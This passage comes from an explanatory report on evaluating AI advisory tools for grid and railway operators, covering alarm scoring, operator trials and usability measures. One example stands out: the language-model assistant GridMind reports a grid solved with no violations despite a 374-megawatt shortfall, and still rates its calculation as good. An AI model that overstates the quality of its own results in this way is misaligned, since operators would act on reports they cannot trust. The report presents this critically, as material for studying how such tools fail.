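If an agent raised several valid alarms, the best one counted. For an alarm raised 40 minutes ahead that names the wrong area, the published formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.67, or about 54 points. The paper's results list 64 points for an alarm like this, which fits a version of the formula that squares the 0.2, since 100 × (1 − 0.2²) × 0.67 is about 64. The paper's other scores also fit the squared version, so the competition software seems to have penalised bad timing less than the published formula does.

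Marot and colleagues gave the imagined operator an attention budget to stop agents from raising alarms constantly. Each alarm used 1 unit, and an agent with less than 1 unit left could not raise one. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

A budget is a reasonable way to discourage nuisance alarms, but a crude model of a person. A useful alarm uses as much of the budget as a false one. The budget also refills at the same rate day and night, whereas in a real control room a fresh crew arrives at the end of the shift. And the same alarm demands more of an operator who is already busy, for example on the phone about another line.

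The two best agents show that the budget rewarded sparing use of alarms. The winner, xd_silly, used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the lines and searched for sequences of up to four actions. It raised an alarm only if no sequence removed the overload. SupremaciaChina relied more on rules and reacted to overloads as they appeared. It sent 0.78 alarms a day, against the winner's 0.63, and could not send one 10% of the time, against 1.5% for the winner. In one January scenario, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and then ran out of budget.

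A low alarm budget could also improve the agents' timing by luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right time, but Marot and colleagues think they would probably have sent another if they had had any budget left.

### What the alarm score measures

The alarm score tests whether an agent can predict its own failure. This is useful because an operator cannot supervise a tool at every moment, and the score at least separates agents that warn before they fail from those that don't. The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and SupremaciaChina before 4 of its 8.

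But the score mixes this ability with skill at running the grid, because every completed week earns 100 points whatever alarms the agent sent. An agent that completed 20 weeks and never raised an alarm would average 50 points, almost as many as the winner's 51.94. False alarms in a completed week don't lower the score either, though they use up the agent's alarm budget. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and gave valid warning of five blackouts. A real operator who learns that only about one alarm in sixteen comes before a blackout may stop treating alarms as urgent, whereas the test's imagined operator always treats them as urgent.

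Counting only the valid alarms creates a different problem, because an agent can become better at running the grid and worse at giving warning of its failures. Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm rule to two example agents and ran each on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in failure. The first agent did nothing to the grid and gave valid warning in 14 scenarios. The second, an expert agent that simulated many possible remedies, gave valid warning in only 10. When the researchers added a check on what would happen if another line failed, the numbers rose to 21 and 13. The idle agent's failures were easy to predict because an overload that nobody corrects usually gets worse. The expert agent solved the easy problems and failed on the hard ones, which gave less warning.

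The largest gap is what operators do after an alarm. A test without operators cannot measure *d*, the rate at which they catch and repair wrong advice. If operators had rescued every week in which the winner gave valid warning, the team would have completed 21 of the 24 weeks. If they had rescued none, the team would have completed 16. If they had made harmful changes in response to false alarms, it could have completed fewer than 16. The winner's alarm score would be 51.94 in all three cases.

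Marot and colleagues say they aim to build trust between people and agents. They divide trustworthiness into reliability, credibility and "intimacy", meaning a relationship that develops as the agent respects the operator's attention. They judged the best agents reliable but not yet trustworthy enough, partly because the agents were poor at identifying the time and place of a failure. These judgments are about the agents' behaviour, as the competition did not measure any operator's trust or reliance.

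### GridMind, an assistant built on language models

GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, answers questions about the grid in ordinary language, whereas the competition agents choose actions. A user can ask it to solve a test grid, raise the demand at one node and list the most dangerous outages. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) explain in *GridMind* that the language model interprets the request, calls conventional power-flow software to do the arithmetic, then checks the output and puts it into words. This design is meant to prevent the model from inventing numbers.

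The researchers tested six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One task was to find the cheapest way to run the power stations within the grid's limits. On the 118-node grid, all six succeeded every time. The other task was to name the five lines whose loss would do the most damage. Five models gave the same list and reported a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported 165%.

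Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for the ranking, but judging by the overload figures, the five models that agreed seem to have been wrong. The two lists share four lines, so if all the models measured overload in the same way, the 165% must come from the line that only GPT-5 Mini included. The other five models would then have left out the worst outage.

In one of the paper's example conversations, GridMind reported that it had solved the 118-node grid with no violations, but production came to 3,868 megawatts and demand to 4,242. A grid cannot run with a shortfall of 374 megawatts. GridMind pointed out the mismatch, suggested that it was a reporting error and recommended checks, but still rated the quality of the calculation as good. A test with operators could show whether someone in a hurry would read as far as the caveat.

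In *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory calls its system a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators, and Kim says it lets them make better and faster decisions with confidence. The reported experiments covered accuracy, speed and reliability on standard grids. They support the claim that language models can call the right software, but because no operators took part, they don't support the claim about operators' decisions.

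Standalone tests of such assistants are becoming stricter. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) gives an agent a set of grid-analysis tools, records every call it makes, and sends its final report to an evaluator that the agent cannot see. The evaluator compares the report with the record, so it can count claims that the agent never checked. The benchmark's stress mode repeats the test with different scenarios and reworded instructions, which would show whether a GridMind-style answer holds up when the phrasing changes. The unsupported claims that the evaluator finds would be good material for wrong-advice trials.

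### How Flatland works

Flatland began at the Swiss railway company SBB and now belongs to an association in Bern, according to *The Flatland Framework* (FOSDEM, 2025), a talk at an open-source software conference. Its competitions have drawn more than 1,000 participants and 4,000 submissions, according to the talk's slides (FOSDEM, 2025). In May 2026, *Flatland-rl* (Egli, 2026) invited entries to another competition, on rescheduling dense traffic after unforeseen events. Entrants can use machine learning or conventional planning methods.

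The simulator represents a railway as a map of square cells. A cell is either empty or holds a piece of track, such as a straight section, a curve or a switch, and only one train can occupy it at a time. At each step, the agent tells each train to go forward, turn left or right, stop, or carry on as before. Trains sometimes break down for a random number of steps. They cannot reverse on open track, so two trains that meet head-on along a single track block each other permanently. This deadlock can spread as other trains queue behind them.

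Researchers can give the agent the whole map, or only a branching view of the track ahead of each train. The branching view shows the next switches, the distance to the destination and any trains in the way. The run ends when every train has arrived or when time runs out. A common score is the completion rate, the share of trains that reach their destination. Researchers also measure how long the trains take and, when the scenario includes a timetable, how late they are.

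Completion rate is a useful measure for an agent learning to avoid deadlocks. It is less informative about dispatching on a working railway, where nearly all trains eventually arrive and passengers care about delays and missed connections. In the simulator, an agent's command also takes effect at the next step, whereas a dispatcher may have to make a telephone call first.

### A dispatching method designed for people but tested without them

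*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that dispatchers could supervise. It involves no machine learning. Trains reserve the track they will soon need, and when two need the same piece, a fixed rule determines which gets it. The rule guarantees that no train waits forever. A further layer lets dispatchers see the reason for each decision and adjust the method's settings within preset limits. Since the same inputs always produce the same decisions, a dispatcher could trace afterwards why a train had to wait.

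The researchers tested it on five Flatland scenarios. Their baseline method ended in deadlock in all five, and in four of them no train got through. With the reservations and the fixed rule, every train got through without deadlock. In the four hard scenarios, the trains finished sooner when the method settled conflicts simply by first come, first served. Ließner and colleagues infer that the reservations and the guarantee against endless waiting prevented the deadlocks, and that finer ranking of trains mattered mainly for speed. They also found that stronger protection for waiting trains reduced efficiency.

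The improvement is large, but a baseline that fails every time is easy to beat. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the results with dispatchers' present practice. They also did not include real signalling or timetable constraints, run user studies or measure effects on people.

The absence of dispatchers matters most for the layer that makes the method "human-centric". Ließner and colleagues compared results with and without this layer, but a policy they had configured in advance changed its settings. They did not separate the effects of the layer's individual parts. A real dispatcher might leave the settings alone, change them too often or, under pressure, repeatedly favour one late train at the expense of all the others. The limits on the settings are meant to contain such mistakes, and a trial in which dispatchers make them would show whether the limits are tight enough.

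### Adding operators: the AI4REALNET project

AI4REALNET runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by Bessa, the project's coordinator. RTE, TenneT and SBB are among the organisations involved. The project covers electricity grids, railways and air traffic, using the simulators Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky. It considers three ways of dividing control: people decide with AI support, people and AI learn from each other, or AI decides under human supervision.

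The project's interface for operators is InteractiveAI. Bessa shows a screen with a live view of the network, a timeline of past events, notifications of risks and suggestions from an AI agent. In a trial, the simulator would send the state of the network to both the operator and the agent. When a problem arose, the interface would display it with the agent's suggestions. The operator would adopt one or choose something else, and the simulator would calculate what happened next. Researchers could therefore observe each step from a notification to its consequences.

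The project is also developing software that predicts when an AI agent will fail. Researchers could use it with InteractiveAI to run the test that the 2021 competition left out. They would stop the agent at its alarm, hand the grid to an operator and count how many runs the operator saved. They would also need runs with false alarms, to see whether the operator made a healthy grid worse.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who work on the project, want AI tools to improve operators' knowledge as well as their decisions. They distinguish between knowledge of the network, the AI's abilities and limits, the operator's own strengths and weaknesses, and how colleagues' decisions fit together. One proposed function, "mirroring", would show operators patterns in their own behaviour to make them aware of their biases. Testing this would take more than one session, because operators may find the feedback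 interesting at first but ignore it a month later.

A simulator built for agents needs some changes before a trial with people can be realistic. Grid2Op normally waits for an agent's next action before it moves on. If it also waits for operators, the trial removes the time pressure that leads people to accept bad advice. If the test grid is a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, even experienced staff won't know the network, so they might rely on a tool more than they would at work. The trial also needs people to play the neighbouring control rooms and field crews.

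### The project's indicators and how a trial could measure them

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Union's research website, describes an evaluation protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Some indicators concern only the software, such as how well an agent handles larger networks. For robustness tests, "perturbation agents" simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, much like the opponent in Grid2Op. The human-centred part of the protocol covers trust, usability and collaboration, and includes procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI. The project also plans to measure recovery after a disturbance and the effects of people and AI learning together.

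The progress report names these areas without giving formulas. The table below shows one possible measure for each as an illustration, based on the measures of team performance introduced earlier. These are not the project's own definitions.

| Area | Possible measure in a grid or railway trial |
|---|---|
| Workload | NASA-TLX score with the tool minus the score without it, for the same operator in matched scenarios |
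| Trust | Change in an operator's questionnaire score after a run with wrong advice |
| Usability | Time from a notification until the operator finds the information needed to check the advice |
| Collaboration | Share of right advice accepted, and share of wrong advice caught and repaired |
| Recovery | Minutes from a failure until the grid is N-1 secure again, or until no further train delay builds up |
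| Learning together | Operator's score without the tool after months of using it, minus the score before |

Recovery time shows why each measure needs testing under several conditions. After a perturbation agent disconnects a line, a crew without the tool might take 31 minutes to make the grid N-1 secure again. In a matched scenario with the tool, the crew takes 24 minutes. In a third scenario, the tool recommends a switching action that overloads another line, and the crew takes 50 minutes. The tool would look helpful on average across many ordinary failures, but its safety depends on how often it gives such advice and whether 50 minutes is too long for that part of the grid.

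If every crew works without the tool first, practice alone could explain any improvement with the tool, so half the crews should start with it. A run in which the tool gives wrong advice should come at a point the crews can't guess. Its effect on trust may carry over into every later run, which is a reason to put some of the ordinary runs before it.

The measure of learning could be negative. An operator who solves 14 of 20 problems unaided before getting the tool, and 11 of 20 comparable problems without it after a year of use, has lost skill even if the team's performance has improved. A simulator session of a day or two cannot detect this long-term risk.

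Besides questionnaires, AI4REALNET is trying physiological data. A module in its public code builds a model for each operator and uses these data to estimate cognitive performance and detect stress in real time. A continuous signal could show the minute an operator became overloaded, but a calm reading would be as ambiguous as a low workload score.

With 62 indicators, it is also easy to find a favourable result by chance. If a tool affected none of them and researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, about three would still appear to show an effect. The project can guard against this by naming in advance the few indicators that will decide whether a tool passes. For control rooms, these should include the share of wrong advice that operators catch.

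### Validation campaigns and published results

According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the project will produce its results in two validation campaigns that apply the framework to a variety of use cases in the simulators. CORDIS reports that by September 2025 the upgraded simulators supported human-in-the-loop testing. According to Bessa's presentation, the grid components were scheduled to be integrated in April 2026 on a computer at RTE. These components form AINETUS, an open-source platform. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* explains that the platform is hosted by LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software. Grid companies and suppliers outside the project will be able to use and extend it.

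No results from either campaign with operators appear to be public yet. In May 2026, CORDIS listed the evaluation protocol, the simulators and many papers on algorithms among the project's results, but no campaign findings. The list includes a user-experience evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues (2025) of GridOptions, a tool already in a control room. The last planned software release is due in March 2027, when the project ends.

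## A grid operator with and without AI advice: the ACAT experiment

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State have run a small trial of the kind that AI4REALNET is preparing. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how one expert solved seven grid problems with and without advice from ACAT, an early AI tool that recommends remedies for contingencies. One participant is too few to show whether ACAT makes operators better or worse. But the researchers recorded both his plans and his actions, and in one scenario his actions differed from his plan in a way that left the grid insecure.

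### The control room and the task

PNNL's simulator, the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, is a replica control room with 16 consoles at three desks and a wall of 40 screens. In a real control room, several people divide the work. *A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles in North America: reliability coordinators approve control actions, balancing authorities manage generation, and transmission operators control substation equipment. In the trial, held in September 2021 under COVID restrictions, one person did all three jobs.

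The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems, according to the companion paper *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). He had worked for several utilities and had real-time control-room experience, but he had not used this grid, its manual or ACAT before. He trained for part of the first of three sessions.

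The experiment used the IEEE 118-bus system, a test grid also used in the 2021 Grid2Op competition. The grid dates from 1962 and lacks much of the information that operators use, so the PNNL team wrote a manual that divides it into three areas, sets operating limits and sets out emergency procedures. The participant had the manual in every trial, so the experiment compares using the manual alone with using the manual and ACAT together.

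Each scenario required the operator to make the grid safe against a contingency. In one example from the paper, the loss of a line would pull the voltage at a substation down to 80% of its nominal value, and the manual allows 15 minutes to prevent this. An operator first looks for a nearby capacitor, which can raise the voltage, then for a running generator, and then for one that could be started. If the voltage would still be too low, the last resort is load shedding, or disconnecting some customers.

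The participant worked at two consoles. On the first, in "study mode", he could try out actions without consequences. He then carried out his solution on the second, which represented the real grid. It is called the live console here, although it was also a simulation.

ACAT displayed its advice as text on a large monitor. An algorithm produced the advice by comparing the current state of the grid with known stable states and working out steps to reach a stable state. A neural network trained on many simulated grid states then checked whether those steps would cause new violations. ACAT was at technology readiness level 3, an early laboratory stage, and its developers had trained it on a single grid with a fixed layout.

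### Time, actions and remaining violations

The researchers scored performance in three ways. Completion time runs from when the problem appears until the participant carries out a solution. The action penalty measures how much the participant changed, combining shifts in generation with discrete actions such as switching equipment. These changes cost money, wear the equipment and put it at risk. The system penalty adds up how far components remain outside their limits, so 0 means no violations remain.

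Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* that Weber's law guided the design of the system penalty. Under this law, the smallest change that people notice grows in proportion to the starting amount. The penalty combines voltages and power flows, so a score of 79 is not a measurement in megawatts and is useful only for comparing solutions.

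The two penalties have to be read together, because an operator who does nothing gets a perfect score on the action penalty but may leave the grid one failure away from a blackout.

The table shows the participant's first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it. The penalties are from the live console, and most of the names in capitals are substations.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Seconds, without / with ACAT | Action penalty, without / with | System penalty, without / with |
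|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, high voltage | Easy | 591 / 0 | 2.29 / 1.20 | 112.69 / 8.41 |
| West, high voltage | Easy | 462 / 103 | 77.09 / 295.57 | 0 / 0 |
| TANNRS-SORENS | Easy | 417 / 630 | 567.80 / 491.35 | 0 / 0 |
| KANAWH-CABINC | Medium | 468 / 918 | 368.93 / 182.30 | 0 / 0 |
| EASTLI-MUSKNG | Medium | 605 / 721 | 447.54 / 592.28 | 0 / 0 |
| OLIVE | Medium | 289 / 148 | 203.43 / 370.45 | 45.63 / 78.99 |
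| South, solution failure | Hard | 560 / 746 | 565.31 / 876.23 | 0.88 / 0 |

The operator took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In this table, he averaged 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it, but the second figure includes the trial listed at 0 seconds, in which he entered a solution from memory. Excluding that scenario, he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it.

Wenskovitch and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the difference between conditions with the scatter among trials, and found no significant effect of ACAT on completion time (p = 0.69). If ACAT made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference in times at least this large in about 69% of such experiments. The result is weak evidence both for an effect and for the absence of one. Given the scatter in the published analysis, the average times would have had to differ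 by nearly four minutes to reach significance, and trials lasted only about ten minutes. The analysis also treats the trials as independent, although they all came from one person who was learning as he went. Its degrees of freedom imply 18 trials, but the published times cover 17, so it may rest on slightly different data.

### How practice distorts the comparison

The trials were meant to alternate between the two conditions, but the participant did each of the first three scenarios (EASTLI-MUSKNG, the hard southern one and TANNRS-SORENS) with ACAT first, when he knew the grid least. He took longer with ACAT in all three, but inexperience could explain that. KANAWH-CABINC is better evidence that ACAT slowed him down, because he had already solved it without ACAT and still took almost twice as long with it. His time with ACAT, 918 seconds, was also just over the 15 minutes that the manual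 allows for correcting the most serious low voltages.

Practice can also make ACAT look more effective than it is. In the northern high-voltage scenario, the system penalty fell from 112.69 to 8.41 because the participant found a better solution in a second run without ACAT, then repeated it in the ACAT run. The researchers report no correlation between penalties and the order of trials, but order clearly affected the result in this scenario.

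The evidence for ACAT is stronger in two scenarios. In KANAWH-CABINC, the action penalty was 182 with ACAT, against 369 on the first attempt without it and 285 on a rerun without it. In TANNRS-SORENS, the action penalty was lower with ACAT even though that trial came first. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool objectively helped in both. They may be right, but they also report that the participant avoided using ACAT in many of the scenarios where he had it, and they don't report how many of its recommendations he followed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the advice.

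### OLIVE: a sound plan and a different action

In the OLIVE scenario, the loss of a transformer would make voltages collapse throughout the western part of the grid. The participant solved the scenario first with ACAT, then without it on another day.

| | Study mode: action penalty | Study mode: system penalty | Live console: action penalty | Live console: system penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ACAT | 527.92 | 0 | 370.45 | 78.99 |
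| Without ACAT | 203.43 | 45.63 | 203.43 | 45.63 |

With ACAT available, the operator found a solution in study mode that removed every violation. On the live console, he carried out a smaller solution that left out switching a reactor, a device that helps control voltage, because he was highly confident that the problem did not require it. His action penalty fell by about 157 points, but the violations returned.

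Without ACAT, the operator found only a partial solution, but he carried out the plan he had tested. The grid ended up closer to its limits than it did with ACAT.

A standalone test of ACAT would not have detected this mistake. It would give ACAT the scenario, apply the recommended actions in a simulator and count the remaining violations, so the score would be the same whether or not the participant later switched the reactor. The formula for team accuracy also leaves out such mistakes, because it assumes that an operator who accepts correct advice carries it out correctly.

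A trial with people could also miss the mistake if researchers scored only the study-mode plans. On those plans, ACAT would have been the clear winner, with a system penalty of 0 against 45.63 without it, but the result on the live console was the reverse. A plan can also score worse than the actions the operator then takes. In the hard southern scenario without ACAT, the participant's study-mode solution had a system penalty of 82.46, but the one he carried out had a penalty of only 0.88.

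One slip is not enough to establish that ACAT caused it. A person who distrusts a tool may be more willing to trim a plan made with its help, but this participant might have taken the same shortcut anyway. The control software could guard against such slips without AI by comparing the live actions with the tested plan, or by repeating the contingency analysis after the last action. In a full crew, the reliability coordinator might also have asked about the missing reactor, so a trial with one person may overstate how often such a slip would go uncorrected.

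### Heart rate variability

The time between beats of a healthy heart varies, and it usually varies less during mental effort. Researchers can therefore use heart rate variability to estimate workload without interrupting the task. The participant wore a harness that recorded his heart's electrical signal, and the researchers calculated several measures from it.

SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between beats. RMSSD reflects the change from each interval to the next:

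RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

Suppose four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. SDNN is about 29 milliseconds and RMSSD about 54. If the same intervals came in ascending order, SDNN would not change, but RMSSD would fall to about 24 because each interval would be closer to the one before.

Another measure, LF/HF, is the strength of slow fluctuations in heart rate, lasting about 7 to 25 seconds each, divided by the strength of faster ones. The researchers took a low SDNN together with a high LF/HF as a sign of heavy workload.

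By these measures, workload was higher with ACAT in three scenarios and lower in one, KANAWH-CABINC. In OLIVE, only some measures indicated a higher workload with ACAT, and the results for TANNRS-SORENS were mixed. The northern high-voltage scenario was left out because the participant solved it from memory too quickly to provide enough data. In their companion paper, Wenskovitch and colleagues averaged over trials and found that variability fell between the third and fifth minutes in both conditions, slightly earlier with ACAT. They suggest that the participant may have spent extra effort checking advice he distrusted.

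These results are less reliable because the recordings were short. The *Guideline for the application of heart rate and heart rate variability* recommends recording for at least five minutes to assess mental workload, and it does not include SDNN among the measures it recommends for this purpose. The OLIVE trial with ACAT lasted 148 seconds, long enough to capture only about six of the slowest fluctuations. However, *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* used RMSSD partly because other studies had calculated it from as little as ten seconds of data.

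Longer recordings would not make heart rate variability a reliable measure of workload. In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight*, SDNN averaged 48.1, 48.9 and 49.2 milliseconds under low, medium and high task load, and neither RMSSD nor LF/HF changed significantly. The review *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports that heart rate variability distinguishes work from rest well but is less sensitive to how hard the work is, and that many other mental states affect it. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* even cites studies in which SDNN rose with workload. A worried participant and a busy one could produce the same reading, so a control-room trial needs another measure to tell them apart.

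### Workload and trust ratings

The participant's workload ratings, from a NASA-TLX questionnaire with a scale of 0 to 5, differed little between the conditions. His averages for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were between 1.29 and 1.86. The ratings differed most in KANAWH-CABINC, where he rated the work as more demanding with ACAT. His heart rate variability suggested that the work was less demanding with ACAT in that scenario, and this was one of the clearest differences in that measure.

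He also rated his own performance at 5, the maximum, in every scenario, including the OLIVE trial with ACAT, which left a system penalty of 78.99. He evidently did not know that the violations had returned.

After each trial, he rated his trust in either ACAT or the written procedures on a scale of 1 to 5. In five scenarios, his mean trust was between 1.73 and 2.29 for ACAT and between 3.00 and 3.33 for the procedures. But in EASTLI-MUSKNG, the first scenario he met, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the procedures. These ratings had dropped by the next ACAT trial. In OLIVE, his faith in both ACAT and the procedures was only 2.00, and the survey did not record why.

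On understandability, he gave his lowest rating (1.86) to the statement that he understood how ACAT would help him with his decisions. He rated the statements about following and predicting what ACAT did between 2.43 and 2.57. Wenskovitch and colleagues infer that more transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that the system's advice also has to improve.

Low trust in a level 3 prototype could reflect good judgement. The participant said he had not seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was, and the trial provides no measured error rate for judging whether his caution was justified.

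### What was wrong with the advice

The developers learned the most from interviewing the participant. ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number instead of the substation names operators use, so the participant had to translate each recommendation before using it. He reported that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. Operators with a 15-minute limit would not have time for this.

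ACAT also recommended load shedding too often and raising generation too rarely. The participant solved all the scenarios without shedding load, though sometimes with violations. ACAT never suggested switching lines or starting offline power stations, which are both common remedies. When it suggested load shedding, it left out information that operators need, such as the effect on reactive power, which supports voltage.

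A standalone test could catch some of these faults if its designers knew to look for them, for example by subtracting points for every customer disconnected. But a plan that blacks out a town to fix a voltage problem might get full marks on a test that counted only remaining violations. The bus numbers would not affect any such score, because a simulator works equally well with numbers or names. One expert showed in a few hours that the labels needed changing, which is a simple repair.

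### Looking for a larger study

PNNL had met similar difficulties before. *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (2009), by Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues, describes a test of two new display tools in the same simulator centre. Seven power system professionals from three utilities worked with or without the tools, and two outside experts rated their performance. Neither tool made a significant difference to overall performance, and median ratings were lower with one of the tools than without it. Greitzer and colleagues blamed the small sample and too little training with the tools, and recommended repeating the experiment with more participants and more training. The ACAT trial, twelve years later, had one participant, and its researchers again concluded that future experiments would need more training.

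Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers. The 2023 paper on the penalties refers to participants in the plural and adds a comparison with the AI alone. In 57% of scenarios, participants changed generation no more with ACAT than without it, as measured by the continuous part of the action penalty. They scored better than ACAT alone in 83%. Those percentages would fit 4 of 7 scenarios and 5 of 6, so they may come from a set as small as the first. They also don't measure violations, which matters because the participant in OLIVE lowered his action penalty by leaving out a step that the grid needed.

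PNNL does not appear to have run a larger trial with and without an AI adviser since, although many more operators have used the simulator. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training for operators from four utilities. The trainer paused to ask them about the state of the grid and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The next course is to teach critical thinking, and *Proposed Critical Thinking Metrics for Power Grid Trainees* (Dowling, Fallon and Andersen, 2026) describes a plan to compare operators before and after it.

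One of the new measures, which compares the displays an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence, would suit a trial of AI advice. Content accuracy is the number of correct displays divided by the total of correct, unnecessary and missed ones. Order accuracy is based on the shared displays, meaning those that appear in both sequences. It is the largest number of them opened in the ideal order, not necessarily consecutively, divided by the number of shared displays. If the ideal sequence is alarms, network diagram, generation, voltage, and an operator opens alarms, generation, network diagram, weather, content accuracy is 3/5, or 0.6, and order accuracy is 2/3, or about 0.67. When operators have an AI tool, a falling content score could show that they had stopped looking at the evidence before accepting its advice, provided that the ideal sequence still included those checks.

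The facilities for a bigger experiment exist. *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026) reports that PNNL has two configurable control rooms and is working with other national laboratories to assess whether to build a shared test network. In July 2026, PNNL announced that it would develop AI tools for grid operators with Amazon Web Services and test them in the simulator, in scenarios such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. The announcement does not state how many operators would take part or mention a comparison with operators working without the tools.

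## An AI tool tested in a working control room: TenneT's GridOptions

ACAT was an early prototype that one engineer tried in a replica control room, but operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT use GridOptions in a real one to prepare for congestion expected within the next 24 hours. In 2025, researchers from TenneT and two universities published a test of GridOptions with every operator who uses it. The operators handled the tool well and found it easy to use. The test doesn't show whether they run the grid more safely with GridOptions, because it didn't include a condition without the tool or a case in which the tool gave poor advice.

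### How GridOptions finds its strategies

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Land there is fairly cheap, so developers want to connect many solar parks, and operators face power flows that are new to them. Each evening, operators check whether the grid will stay within its limits the next day. GridOptions looks for ways to relieve the expected congestion by switching alone, which avoids paying power stations to change their output.

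In a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, which changes the paths power can take. A strategy in GridOptions sets the arrangement of all nine substations for every time step of the day, with no more than three couplers open at once.

The tool is designed to meet five objectives: low line loading with all equipment in service, low line loading after any single failure, few switching moments, few opened couplers and small changes at each step. These objectives conflict, as three invented strategies show. Strategy A needs no switching and loads the busiest line to 99% of its limit, B needs two switching actions and reaches 90%, and C needs six and reaches 84%. If each action counts as much as half a percentage point of loading, C has the lowest total, at 87. At two points per action,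 B is lowest at 94, and at five points, A is lowest at 99.

GridOptions draws many random sets of weights, rather than fixing one set, and finds the best strategies for each. It then groups similar strategies and keeps 20 to 30 that differ in their trade-offs and in the substations they use. Commercial grid software recalculates the power flows more exactly. The operator chooses a strategy from a table that shows the highest loading in each hour and the number of substations to switch, with yellow or red cells where loading passes a warning threshold. This version uses exhaustive calculation and optimisation, and its developers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

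TenneT first gave its control room operators a simpler version of the tool, which checked a fixed shortlist of strategies against each new day's forecast. A full search took too long, and operators would have had to study a new set of unfamiliar strategies every day before they could safely use one. The developers planned to update the list about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. However, a fixed list is less likely to contain the right remedy on an unusual day.

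According to the developers, simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, and they also improved on the strategies operators often consider. These results were calculated for the strategies alone, so they belong with those of standalone tests.

### The 2025 evaluation

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. One at a time, the operators filled in a questionnaire on trust in AI and then worked through 11 sub-tasks. The researchers recorded whether each operator completed each sub-task alone, completed it with help or failed.

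Three of the eight took part in a second round. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and one who had done less well, as a check. The three carried out a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, then rated their workload and the tool's usability.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
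|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the designed interaction pattern | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between users | 99.3 | 3 |
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

Four operators completed every sub-task without help. Two had a question only about the substation drawings at the end, two needed help more often, and nobody failed. If a sub-task completed with help earned half credit, the mean score of 90 would mean operators needed help in about 18 of the 88 attempts. The paper gives a standard deviation of 6.1, but with four perfect scores and a mean of 90 it must be at least 10, so the 6.1 may be a standard error.

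### The Joint Control Framework

The two highest scores come from a method for describing how people and machines share a task. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, set out the Joint Control Framework, which places the events of an episode on a timeline. Each event is something that a person or machine perceives, decides or does. The researcher also assigns it to one of six levels, which for a grid operator are:

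- the physical equipment
- the carrying out of a specific plan
- general plans that operators can reuse
- values, such as the balance between safety and efficiency
- goals
- the operator's overall view of the situation

For example, reading the load on one line is perception at the physical level, and picking the best strategy is a decision at the level of values.

For GridOptions, the pattern has 20 steps. The operator opens the tool and chooses the data in four steps, finds the congestion in six, and finds a remedy in ten. In the last two steps, the operator opens a drawing of the substation and reads which switches to operate.

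Viebahn and colleagues built two measures on this framework. Agreement compares what operators did with what the designers expected, and consistency compares the operators with one another. Both take the form

Score = 100 − s

where s is a standard deviation around the reference pattern. A score of 99.3 therefore doesn't mean that operators performed 99.3% of the steps. Agreement was 100 because operators did nothing that the designers had not foreseen. Consistency was slightly lower because operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, as they already knew which switches the strategy required.

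Those are the steps in which an operator could notice a wrong switching action. Skipping them is reasonable when the tool offers a short list of familiar strategies, but it would be risky if the tool offered new ones every day, and neither score would be much help in detecting that risk. An operator could also follow all 20 steps and still choose a bad strategy. The measures are better suited to finding flaws in the interface, such as a screen that makes operators go back and forth between two tables.

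### The System Usability Scale

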